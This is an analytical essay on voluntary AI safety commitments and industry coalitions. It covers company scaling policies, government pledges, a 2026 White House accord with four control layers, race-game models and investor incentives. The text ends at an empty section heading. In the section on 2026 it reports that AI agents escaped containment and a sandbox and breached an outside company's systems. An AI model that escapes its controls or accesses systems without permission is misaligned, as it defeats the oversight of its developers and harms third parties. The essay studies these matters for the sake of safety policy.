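# Market Incentives for Voluntary AI Safety Commitments, and Whether Industry Coalitions Entrench Power

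## What have AI companies promised, and to whom?

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise about safety practice that no law required the company to make. AI developers began making many such promises in 2023, some months after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT reached a mass audience. The most important come from frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the most capable level. These include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), and Elon Musk's xAI. Most of their promises concern how a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities (such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon), how it protects the model from theft, and which outsiders it allows in to check. Since autumn 2026, the companies have also been discussing whether to build the next generation of models more slowly.

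Companies form a coalition when they adopt shared safety commitments or run a safety body together. Coalitions have no police to enforce their members' promises, so the worth of a promise depends a good deal on who can act when a company breaks it.

### Four forms of commitment

A company's own policy is the loosest form of commitment. Anthropic published the first well-known one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under it, the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and promises stronger safeguards as those abilities grow. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published similar frameworks within a year. Such a policy binds the company until its managers change it, and outsiders can enforce it only indirectly. The US Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives consumers about its practices, and shareholders can sue over statements that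 misled them. In 2025 California passed a stricter measure, a law known as SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it or face fines. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic responded with two documents, a compliance framework for the state and the scaling policy that the company means "for real". If he is right, the law covers only the compliance framework, and the policy that actually guides the company remains voluntary.

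A pledge to a government has a larger audience but hardly more legal force. The company signs it, often at a ceremony, and the officials who negotiated it can later praise the company, embarrass it or ignore the pledge. They usually cannot sue for breach, because a statement of intent is not a contract. Any leverage they have comes from their other powers, mainly regulation and procurement.

The third form is membership of an industry body. The main example is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum funds safety research, writes up good practice and lets its members share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Members commit only to the duties of membership. In principle such a body can expel a company that misbehaves, but representatives of the member companies sit on the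 Forum's board, so a member would be disciplined by its own employees and those of its rivals.

Competitors can also make binding commitments directly to each other. Under a pacing agreement, developers would slow or time capability development so that safety work can keep up. This is in theory the strongest form of commitment, because each party could enforce the contract against the others. But it is also the form competition lawyers like least, because rivals who jointly hold back a product look like a cartel, and courts will not enforce the agreement if it is illegal.

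(The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which a company signs to show that it complies with a statute, fits none of the four forms neatly.)

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. Nine more companies signed over the following year. The companies promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, publish what their models could and could not do, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. But several of the promises applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies said they intended to keep the commitments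 until regulation on the same matters came into force.

Ten months later, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments secured firmer commitments. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next major summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds above which the company would regard a model's risks as intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. Each company set its own thresholds, which is a large loophole. Still, the commitments included a condition under which a company must stop and a deadline at which anyone could check whether its framework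 existed.

The next arrangement in the United States was harder to check because the White House kept its terms confidential. An executive order of 2 June 2026 rested on a voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier systems. In September, a group of advocates asked the President to release the framework. Their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected in particular to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems. Customers, investors and rivals can't hold a company to terms that only the company and the government can read.

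### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the newest pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed pledges in 2023 and at Seoul, did not sign this one, and neither did any company from outside the United States.

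The words "Super Intelligence" in the title reflect a change in official vocabulary more than a claim about any particular model. An executive order that day directed federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

The Accord is short. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the wording, which commits each company to four layers of control:

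1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats get particular mention, and the controls must keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team with the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
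3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses from outside whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the work, receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditors, and ensures that the company remedies what they find.

In the third layer, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, and nobody in the scheme is responsible for saying how much control is enough. A developer with modest controls that work as designed could therefore pass such an audit, while one with ambitious controls that sometimes fail could do badly.

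The signatories also left out most of the terms that would let an outsider catch them breaking their promises. They set no deadline and no penalty. As Business Standard points out, they named no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to show them to a regulator or the public. The Accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments because it has no date and no condition for stopping. But it is stronger on outside scrutiny, because the six 2026 signatories each promised to bring in an auditor, while the Seoul signatories only had to explain how, if at all, outsiders took part in their risk assessments.

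Two other passages may eventually matter more than the layers. In one, the signatories accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. In the other, they agree to keep meeting to set standards and best practices for safety. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #188*, took the second passage as permission for the developers to meet and agree on safety standards. That is plausible as a political reading, but a president's signature does not make a voluntary text a statute or change antitrust law.

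### Why coordination became urgent in 2026

During 2026 several developers found that their AI agents (models that act on computers with some independence) had accessed outside systems without permission. In July, for example, OpenAI's models escaped containment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* came out the same month, supported by 1,134 staff of OpenAI and other developers, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In September another OpenAI agent escaped a sandbox, the sealed environment in which a developer trains and tests a model, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. Its leaders later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost",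 since a company that pauses alone loses ground to those that continue. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might slow its most advanced work and would seek coordination with other developers, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in his mid-September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and restated them in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). First, companies should take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. Second, democratic governments and industry should together govern the pace of AI. Third, the United States should seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. A company could deliver only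 the first step by itself, and Anthropic committed to it at once, without waiting for anyone else.

OpenAI made the same commitment. Both companies have since let evaluators in, but thezvi judges that neither has given them an employee's full access, because developers have intellectual property to protect and find the arrangement expensive and annoying. Amodei counts the Accord as support for "similar steps across the industry". That overstates the Accord's support, since an ordinary outside auditor who never works alongside the staff would satisfy its third layer.

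The second essay, published on 30 November, is an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises the five principles:

- Developers must assess risks before they train advanced models or put them to use inside the company.
- Independent testers examine the models, and the government can block one that they find unsafe.
- Embedded evaluators work inside the companies.
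- A speed limit applies to recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. Amodei floats a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model for that purpose.
- Developers must meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

Amodei wants this law to set a minimum standard, with states mostly free to go further, and he does not want compliance to shield a company from liability.

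Anthropic has started on parts of this alone. Amodei says it delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also applies its own version of the speed limit, with a 14-day wait, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the six weeks Anthropic would have spent anyway. The 14-day wait is more informative because it is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei would impose on everybody by law. That gap gives a rough idea of how much restraint a leading company will accept while its rivals remain free.

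On the same day, Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on OpenAI's website. They propose that developers should observe limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that these limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They also propose that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

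For a measuring stick they suggest perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. One takes a passage that the model has not seen, records the probability *p* that the model gave to each successive word (strictly, each token, which may be a piece of a word), averages the negative logarithms over all *N* words, and takes the exponential:

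perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(word *i* | the words before it) )

A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower score means a better model. Rivals could in principle compare their models this way, but only after agreeing on the test passages and how to divide them into units. thezvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI's published scores are for its base models. A base model has not yet gone through the later stages of training, which can add a great deal of ability, so a limit on perplexity alone would miss those gains.

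Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers keep to it, or what would happen to a developer that broke it. The Accord leaves the same questions open. Amodei's outline partly answers them, but only by assigning the work to a government.

Some politicians do not want to wait for the companies. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and halt advanced AI development until Congress regulates it. The companies are writing proposals for Congress, but Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and may soon write their own.

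Company leaders seem to differ on whether joining is good for business. Amodei believes it is. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible companies win recruits, and sometimes customers, until rivals copy them. Altman and Brockman sound less sure, since they want shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Three days after their post, Brockman told OpenAI's staff in a separate memo, quoted by Mint, that the company's most important business metric would be "top-line revenue", though he also promised to keep safety and security in everything it does. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic did so in November. The commitments could hold without much enforcement if investors and customers reward safety, but otherwise each signatory has a reason to do the minimum.

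The other question is who gains power from a coalition. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asked why the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Amodei, who was proposing to set the pace, ran the company that was winning. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, fear that under Amodei's plan companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval" (quoted in Common Dreams). Such worries grow if the companies obtain an antitrust exemption to coordinate. A few large developers that agree on what counts as safe may protect themselves from new competitors as well as protecting the public from a reckless rival.

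## Why would a company bind itself when its rivals may not?

A company that keeps a safety promise hires evaluators, gives up computing time and releases its model later than it could have, all at its own expense. Much of the benefit goes to people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders, and some goes to its competitors. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* acknowledged that no developer could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A company might still make a promise if it can keep enough of the benefit, and it might honor that promise if breaking it would harm the company more than keeping it.

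### Why the market underpays for safety

In most industries a company has selfish reasons to make safe products. Buyers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages to the injured, and regulators impose fines. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that these pressures exist for AI too, but look weaker there.

Much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on outsiders, which economists call an externality. If a model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer even if the hospital never bought anything from the developer. Liability law can make the developer pay for some of this harm, but only up to what it has. A catastrophe that does ten times a company's value in damage costs its shareholders no more than one that just bankrupts it, so, as Askell and colleagues note, companies may give the worst outcomes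 too little weight.

Safety is also a credence good, meaning a buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. A bank that has used a model for a year without trouble still doesn't know whether the model would help to build a biological weapon, or how it would behave in rare situations. The developer may not know either. Buyers who cannot tell a careful company from a careless one have little reason to pay the careful one more. Trust can make this worse. *Trust or Check?* (2026) defines trust in an AI system as checking it less, and warns that companies can end up shifting growing risks onto their users.

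An accident at one developer hurts the others as well. Customers who can't tell the companies apart become wary of all of them, and a legislature that reacts to the accident writes a law for the whole industry. Axios traced the growing calls for government intervention in 2026 to a series of disclosures by individual developers, among them the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Any such intervention would apply to OpenAI's rivals too. So each company has a reason to care about its rivals' safety, which is probably the best commercial argument for a coalition. But each company also has less reason to prevent its own accidents, because its rivals bear part of the damage.

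How much this matters depends on how valuable it is to be first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that late entrants sometimes do better, since they can copy the leader and avoid its mistakes, and say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic cases. They argue that drug companies, which also race to market, have not abandoned safety because regulation, liability and buyers' caution have already raised minimum safety standards in older industries. AI companies started without much of that pressure.

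### Safety programmes as clubs

If a coalition makes accidents less likely, it also reduces the chance of the harsh laws that might follow them. Every developer benefits, including those that stayed out, so a company can free ride while the others take the precautions. If enough companies reason this way, the coalition never forms, even though all of them would have been better off with it.

The political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski studied how voluntary programmes get round this problem, mainly in environmental management. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), they treat a programme as a club. In economics, a club provides a benefit that many members can share but outsiders can be denied, such as a swimming pool. In a voluntary programme, that benefit is mostly reputation. Everyone breathes the cleaner air, but only a certified company may put the certificate on its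 website. This club benefit rewards members for serving the public in ways they would not otherwise be paid for.

An AI coalition could offer its members more than a certificate. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways for developers to work together, including joint testing, shared incident reports and pooled computing power for safety work. A coalition could reserve any of these for its members. But if it withholds incident reports from outsiders to make membership attractive, it makes an accident at an outside company more likely, and its members will share the damage.

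A club also risks what economists call adverse selection. The companies that most need a safety label are those whose practices would put off a buyer who looked closely. If joining is easy and nobody checks, these companies have a strong reason to sign up. Buyers eventually learn that the label means little and stop paying for it, and then the careful companies, which have been spending money on compliance, have no reason to stay.

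Strict standards with outside checks discourage careless companies from joining, because they cost those companies more than careful ones. A developer that already tests its models thoroughly has little extra to pay, while a careless one must build a testing operation from nothing. (The developers that find it easiest to join may then also be those that change least.) But if a programme is so strict that only two companies join, the others can still cause an accident that leads to a harsh law for everybody, and few buyers will have heard of the label. The organisers can recruit more companies by relaxing the rules, but this makes the label less informative. Prakash and Potoski therefore consider enforcement separately from the standards. A programme with moderate standards can still be credible if outsiders audit the members, the results are public and violators lose something. The White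 House Accord has the audits but not the other two.

### When joining pays, and when keeping the promise pays

A company deciding whether to join can compare its position inside the coalition with its position outside. Say that a harsher law would cost it *L*, and that the law has probability *h* if the company stays out and *h* − *q* if it joins. Outside, it expects to lose *h*·*L* to the law. Inside, it expects to lose (*h* − *q*)·*L* and also pays the cost of compliance, *c*. In return it earns *r*, the premium that customers pay for safety, and *b*, any further benefit that the coalition reserves for members. When one subtracts the outside position from the inside one, *h* drops out, and joining pays if

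*r* + *q*·*L* + *b* > *c*

Suppose a company would spend $6 million a year to comply with a voluntary safety commitment. Customers would pay it a premium of $2 million, and joining would reduce the chance of a harsher law, which would cost the company $30 million, by 5 percentage points. The expected gain is 2 + 0.05 × 30 = $3.5 million, less than the cost of complying. If the coalition adds a members-only benefit worth $5 million, the gain rises to $8.5 million and joining becomes profitable.

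The same numbers also reproduce free riding. Imagine five such companies without the members-only benefit, each of which lowers the chance of the law by another 5 points when it joins. If all five join, the chance falls by 25 points, which is worth 7.5 to each of them. Add the premium of 2, subtract the cost of 6, and each company is better off by 3.5. Yet a company that stays out while the other four join gains 6 from the lower risk of a law and pays nothing. Each would rather have 6 than 3.5, so none joins and all of them get nothing. With the members-only benefit of 5, a member gains 8.5 and staying out loses its appeal. (The premium might shrink once every company has the label, since no buyer would then have a reason to prefer one over another.)

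The term *q*·*L* varies a good deal between companies. A small developer hardly affects whether Congress acts, so its *q* is close to zero. The last large company to hold out may have a high *q*, especially if officials have said they will legislate unless everybody joins. A company that wants the law, as Amodei says he does, may put *L* near or below zero, in which case fear of regulation would not explain why it joins.

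Once inside, a company can save the cost of compliance by quietly breaking its promise. If *d* is the chance that somebody detects the breach and *P* is what the company then loses, keeping the promise pays if

*d*·*P* ≥ *c*

With *c* still at 6 and a one-in-ten chance of detection, the loss must be at least 60. If the chance is one in two, a loss of 12 is enough.

It is hard for a coalition to inflict a loss of 12 or 60 through expulsion, its most natural penalty. In the example, an expelled company loses benefits worth 8.5 a year but saves 6 a year in compliance costs, so it is only 2.5 a year worse off. Its losses would take almost five years to reach 12 and 24 years to reach 60, even before discounting later losses, which companies care less about. An AI developer that expects the next two years to decide the market will have little fear of expulsion, so the coalition also needs to threaten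 something larger, such as fines, lost contracts or customers leaving.

These conditions treat *c* as a fixed cost. But in a race, the largest part of *c* may be the cost of delay, which depends on how fast rivals are moving. Formal models of AI races are mostly about this relationship.

### How a race makes caution expensive

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Teams also have a level of enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0, where they don't mind who succeeds,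 to 1, where they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s*·*e* to it. The cut also makes a disaster slightly more likely in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. At the equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *s*·*e*/*μ* = 1/*n*, and therefore

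*s* = *μ*/(*e*·*n*), or 1 if that is smaller

When *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If two teams halve their enmity, they choose complete safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

More surprisingly, the chance of disaster here rises from 50 to 67 percent if each of the two teams learns its own capability, or if both learn each other's as well. A team that finds out it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and so does a leading team that can see a rival close behind. But these teams choose only once, cannot react to each other and cannot make promises. The model therefore explains why caution puts a team at a disadvantage better than it explains what a coalition could do about it.

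A newer game, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), shows how little one company can do alone. Two companies each earn 59 if both develop safely throughout. A company that is reckless while its rival stays safe earns 121.6, unless a disaster wipes out its earnings. Mutual safety is therefore stable only if the chance of disaster is at least 51.5 percent, the point at which recklessness also earns 59 on average. When both companies are already reckless, each earns 68 if it escapes disaster, while a company that turns safe alone earns 5.4. Each therefore does better by staying reckless until the chance of disaster passes 92.1 percent. Between those two thresholds, mutual safety and mutual recklessness are both stable, and a company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

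Askell and colleagues turn that expectation into a calculation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two cautious companies earn 10 each and two careless ones earn 4 each. If only one is cautious, it earns nothing and its careless rival earns 8. A company that believes its rival will be cautious with probability *p* expects 10*p* from caution and 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from carelessness. Caution is better once *p* exceeds two thirds, so evidence that the rival can be trusted may be enough. But if the careless company would earn 12 from exploiting a cautious rival, no amount of trust is enough, because a company certain of its rival's caution would still earn more by being careless. Caution then requires something that removes the extra gain, such as an expected penalty of 4.

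Askell and colleagues identify four conditions besides trust that favour cooperation: a larger gain when everyone is cautious, a smaller loss for a company whose caution goes unreturned, a smaller gain from exploiting others, and a larger loss when everyone is careless. Club benefits increase the gain from shared caution, and penalties reduce the gain from exploiting others. Askell and colleagues also warn that a vague agreement may leave it unclear what counts as a breach. In the terms used above, *d* can then be low even when inspectors see everything, because nobody can say that what they saw broke the agreement.

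### What the models assume about catching cheats

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents the model closest to a voluntary safety coalition. Two companies race towards a prize. Careful development costs money and moves a company one step per round, while careless development costs nothing and moves it, say, 1.5 steps. A careless company may lose everything to a disaster. At that speed, if the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent, the companies would earn more in total by being careful but drift into carelessness anyway. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone.

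In the model by Han and colleagues, companies may promise each other to be careful before the race, and the promise holds only if both make it. If a company breaks the promise, its partner or an outside institution can slow its progress. A company that never promised faces no punishment. Successful strategies spread by imitation through a population of 100 players. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the winning strategy is to promise, keep the promise with anyone who also made it, punish those who break it, and be careless against anyone who refused. Being careless against those who refused removes their advantage, because a committed company does not let a rival win by staying out. This rule would be uncomfortable for a real coalition, since its members would respond to reckless rivals by being reckless themselves.

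Voluntary promises also do better than blanket punishment at low levels of risk, where careless development benefits the companies as a whole and honest risk-takers can decline to promise. This part of the result deserves some suspicion because it measures social good by adding up the companies' own payoffs, which leaves out bystanders. If they were counted, careful development would be worthwhile at lower levels of risk.

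The larger gap is that nobody in this model can hide a breach. The payoffs don't include a chance of detection, so *d* is in effect 1 for anyone who wants to punish. Even with certain detection, cheats survive when the punishment slows the punisher as much as the cheat. The case for voluntary commitments in this model therefore depends on both reliable detection and punishment that slows the cheat more than the punisher.

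Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, ask who would detect unsafe developers and what incentive they would have to do it. In their model, a government requires every developer to hire a private regulator. A thorough regulator catches an unsafe developer 60 percent of the time but earns one unit less than a sham regulator, which catches nobody. Developers can see which kind they face before they decide how to behave.

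Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch fails because developers behave safely under a thorough regulator, which then collects no bounties and is left with its loss of 1. The regulator saves money by becoming a sham, and developers go back to cutting corners. Under what Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives, the government instead pays every regulator 1.2 and takes the money back from any that missed an unsafe developer. A thorough regulator ends up with 0.2 and a sham one with nothing, so regulators do better by being thorough. The scheme doesn't always work, because some regulators in the simulation grow complacent once developers behave well, and the unsafe behaviour returns for a while.

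The scheme works only if the government has its own inspectors who can find what the regulators missed. It is also compulsory, so it offers only indirect support for a voluntary coalition. But it does expose a weakness in the Accord, which gives nobody the job of checking what a company's chosen auditor overlooked. That auditor gains little from being thorough and may lose a client as a result.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that two companies can sometimes restrain themselves without auditors, formal penalties or even a contract. In their model, both firms care only about profit and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm racing at full speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Each firm is deterred from racing because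 the other would start racing too.

The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is compared with how profitable it is. Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger by the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would give racing the same value as it has under the actual risk. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* the speed of safety research, on a scale where a firm's maximum speed is 1. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), lasting restraint is impossible. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint is stable and unconditional racing is not. Between these boundaries, both restraint and unconditional racing are stable. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

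In their example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader faces a rival that will never slow down. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up, its total value is 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit. If it races on, it gets 0.3448. The difference is only about 1.5 percent, but it is enough to keep the leader racing, even though both firms would have preferred joint restraint. When the loss is that small, a modest club benefit might make slowing down worthwhile.

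Detection matters when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm see its rival's models only when the rival releases them. The longer the delay before release, the bigger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival reacts. In the middle range of danger, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough. At high danger, it can survive any delay because both firms fear the disaster more than they want the lead, though both firms racing also remains a possible outcome. These results assume that the firms agree on how dangerous racing is. An executive who thinks the danger is exaggerated will act as if it were low.

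Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas ignorance makes teams safer in Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can retaliate, while Armstrong's teams have no chance to respond to what they learn. Embedded evaluators might preserve both the threat of retaliation and the safety benefit of ignorance if they quickly reported that a company had moved faster than it had committed to, without revealing how far ahead it was.

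### What changes with more competitors

Many race models assume only two players because this makes them simpler. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a contest between two identical players the standard assumption and concedes that the real race may have more. The assumption matters most for Fudenberg and Koh's result, because a third developer that kept racing would take the lead and bring the danger back, whatever the other two had arranged.

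Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between AI labs and varies the number of labs. The race runs from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving there earlier improves a lab's chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them.

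| | Length of the race (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 14.6 | 81% |
| All labs under one common rule | 69 | 6% |

With three labs, each has two reasons to go faster. It counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and it gains by taking the prize from the others. A common rule removes both reasons, because it makes the labs count the whole danger and leaves them nothing to gain by racing for a prize that somebody will win anyway.

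These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest so that three labs would race at that speed. The effect of extra labs on each lab's behaviour also depends on the assumption that adding a lab does not by itself add danger at a given pace. If each lab instead brings its own fixed danger, individual labs may slow down as their number grows beyond three, although the total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated.

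In the model, voluntary pledges on speed work poorly. One lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would. A promise by all the labs to keep to the common pace would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again and the model contains no penalty to stop it. Pledges on safety work alone lose part of their effect. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab must spend on safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent, but the labs raise the share they spend on capability research from 50 to 75 percent. Gan draws the same lesson about the Accord, whose audits may make development safer without slowing it. But the model leaves out revenue from customers during the race, so *r* is zero by construction, and the model cannot be used to test whether buyers who reward caution would change the result.

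Gan finds one way to slow the race without a rule. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the common pace. In practice, labs publish later and less completely, and their publications would also reach foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

Having fewer competitors reduces the danger in most of these models, but not all. When the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can slightly reduce the danger. This is because only weak teams gamble on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. With *μ* = 4 and enmity of one half, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues regard such cases as unusual, and their main advice about the number of teams is to encourage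 mergers. Merging would make a promise easier to police but leave customers with fewer companies to choose from.

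## Do investors reward companies for safety?

Frontier AI developers rely largely on investors' money. Anthropic alone had raised about $141 billion by the end of June 2026, a figure that *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, takes from the company's prospectus (the document that describes a company to investors before it first sells shares to the public). If investors preferred careful developers, a company that slowed down for safety would lose less than the race models predict. But investors could also increase that loss by moving their money to whichever company grows fastest.

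### What investors can do

The simplest way for investors to reward a company is to pay more for its shares. A company with a higher share price can raise the same money by selling fewer shares, so its existing owners keep more of the business, and the shares it gives its employees are worth more. Investors who valued safety would therefore lower a safer company's cost of capital, the return it has to offer the people who fund it.

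A common way of valuing companies shows when selfish investors would do this. Let *E* be next year's profit, *k* the yearly return that investors require, *v* the yearly growth in profit and *a* the yearly chance of an accident that ruins the company. Then, roughly,

value = *E*/(*k* + *a* − *v*)

A safety measure raises a company's share price only if investors think it lowers the annual chance of ruin by more than it lowers annual growth. Suppose a hypothetical company expects a profit of $6 billion, growing at 5 percent a year. If its investors require a 10 percent annual return and see a 1 percent chance of ruin each year, the company is worth $100 billion. A safety measure that halves the chance of ruin raises that value to about $109 billion, but if it also slows growth to 4.5 percent, the value stays at $100 billion.

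The formula includes harm to outsiders only if the company has to pay for it. It cannot include human extinction, because no investor would be alive to profit from predicting it. Comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, thezvi observes that if AI kills everyone, "the stock and the bond perform identically".

In the United States, shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough can also put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting, although most such proposals are only advisory. In February 2024, 37.5 percent of the votes at Apple supported a request for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. A similar proposal could win a majority at Microsoft or Amazon, where each share has one vote. It has little chance at Meta or at Google's parent company, Alphabet, because their founders control the result through special shares with ten votes each. A report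 also costs a company much less than delaying a product, so shareholders who vote for a report may well oppose a delay.

Large investors in a private company can ask for more, such as a board seat, a veto over certain decisions, or the right to pay in stages as the company meets safety conditions. These demands work best when the company needs money and has few other offers. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it is not in that position. Google and Amazon, which are among its largest backers and also compete with it, hold shares without ordinary voting rights.

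Large, diversified funds have a different reason to care about safety. A pension fund or index fund owns a small piece of almost every listed company, so it bears some of the harm that one company does to the others. Suppose a fund has 2 percent of its money in an AI developer and 98 percent in the rest of the market. Suppose also that a reckless decision would raise the developer's value by 10 percent but create a 1 percent chance of a disaster that cuts the value of everything else by 30 percent. The fund would gain 0.2 percent of its total value from the developer and expect to lose 0.29 percent on its other holdings, so it would rather the developer were careful. A founder whose whole fortune is in the developer would prefer the reckless decision.

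Some large shareholders have told companies what they expect of them on AI. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, for instance, published its views on responsible AI in 2023, asking boards to take responsibility for AI and companies to manage its risks. But an index fund cannot threaten to sell, because it has to hold whatever is in the index. It also owns the chipmakers and data-centre companies that earn their revenue from the race to develop AI. It gains little if one developer slows down while another carries on, since the danger to the rest of its portfolio remains. Diversified funds therefore benefit more from restraint across the industry than from good conduct by any single company.

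### What Anthropic told investors about the cost of safety

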